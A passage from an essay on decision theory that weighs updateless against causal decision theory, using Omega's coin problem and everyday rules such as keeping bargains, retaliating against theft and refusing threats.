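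Clifton and DiGiovanni give the example of someone who can't assign precise probabilities. She can use a rule to determine which plans are permissible given her imprecise beliefs, then pick one for another reason, perhaps because it respects more moral constraints. This protects her from sure losses without requiring her to maximize expected utility under a precise prior.

In the coin problem with $10 and $20, choosing $20 both times dominates choosing $10 both times. Someone who habitually takes the larger sum avoids choosing $10 both times without having to compare the four policies.

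Refusing to pay Omega isn't a dominated strategy, because people who refuse do better on tails. Avoiding dominated strategies therefore doesn't require paying. A follower of UDT would also refuse if her prior gave heads almost no weight. To justify paying, she needs a reason to use a prior that gives heads more weight, and Clifton and DiGiovanni argue that such reasons must come from principles other than "winning".

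### Rules for ordinary life

An everyday rule can conform to UDT even if most of the reasons for following it don't depend on UDT. Keeping bargains is the clearest example. Suppose a trader could save $100 by cheating a partner, who would then never deal with her again. Each future deal is worth $30 to her, and after each deal there is a probability d of another. She can expect d/(1 − d) future deals if she keeps the bargain. Together they are worth more than $100 if d is above about 77%, in which case even a follower of CDT should keep it.

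Retaliating against theft is a similar case. It costs Alice 50 to retaliate after Bob has stolen from her, but by UDT's calculation the policy of retaliating is better by 6. If she hedges, she should retaliate only if her credence in UDT is above 89%. But suppose other would-be thieves will hear that she retaliated and be deterred as Bob should have been. Deterring each of them reduces her expected losses by 6, so if there are nine or more, CDT also recommends retaliating.

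| Rule | Support that doesn't depend on UDT | A case where UDT adds a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keep bargains | Reputation, future dealings, the law, honesty | A final, secret dealing with someone who foresaw whether she would pay |
| Refuse threats | Giving in invites more threats | A single secret threat from someone who foresaw her response |
| Pay up after losing a fair gamble | Her promise, and the chance to gamble again | A gamble she never agreed to, such as Omega's |

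The cases in the right-hand column seem to be rare. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that most supposed everyday examples of Newcomb's problem aren't real ones. Once an agent takes account of what she already knows about herself, as in the tickle defence, she learns little more from her choice about how others have responded to her. He also points out that AI systems that can read each other's source code could cooperate while following only CDT, since each can make its cooperation depend on what it reads.

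Secret threats are the most doubtful case for someone who hedges. She should refuse to pay the blackmailer if giving in would encourage others, or if she could easily bear the threatened harm. But if a one-off threat would ruin her and refusing would deter nobody, even a high credence in UDT isn't enough to justify refusing. Hedging therefore doesn't support a rule of never giving in to threats.

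Bargains are different, because people often can't tell whether they are in one of the exceptional cases. Suppose someone could gain $100 by breaking a promise, but the loss of trust would cost her $5,000 if anyone found out. By CDT's standard, breaking it is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below 2%. If she can't reliably tell a 1% chance from a 5% chance, she may do better to keep all such promises than to judge each one separately.
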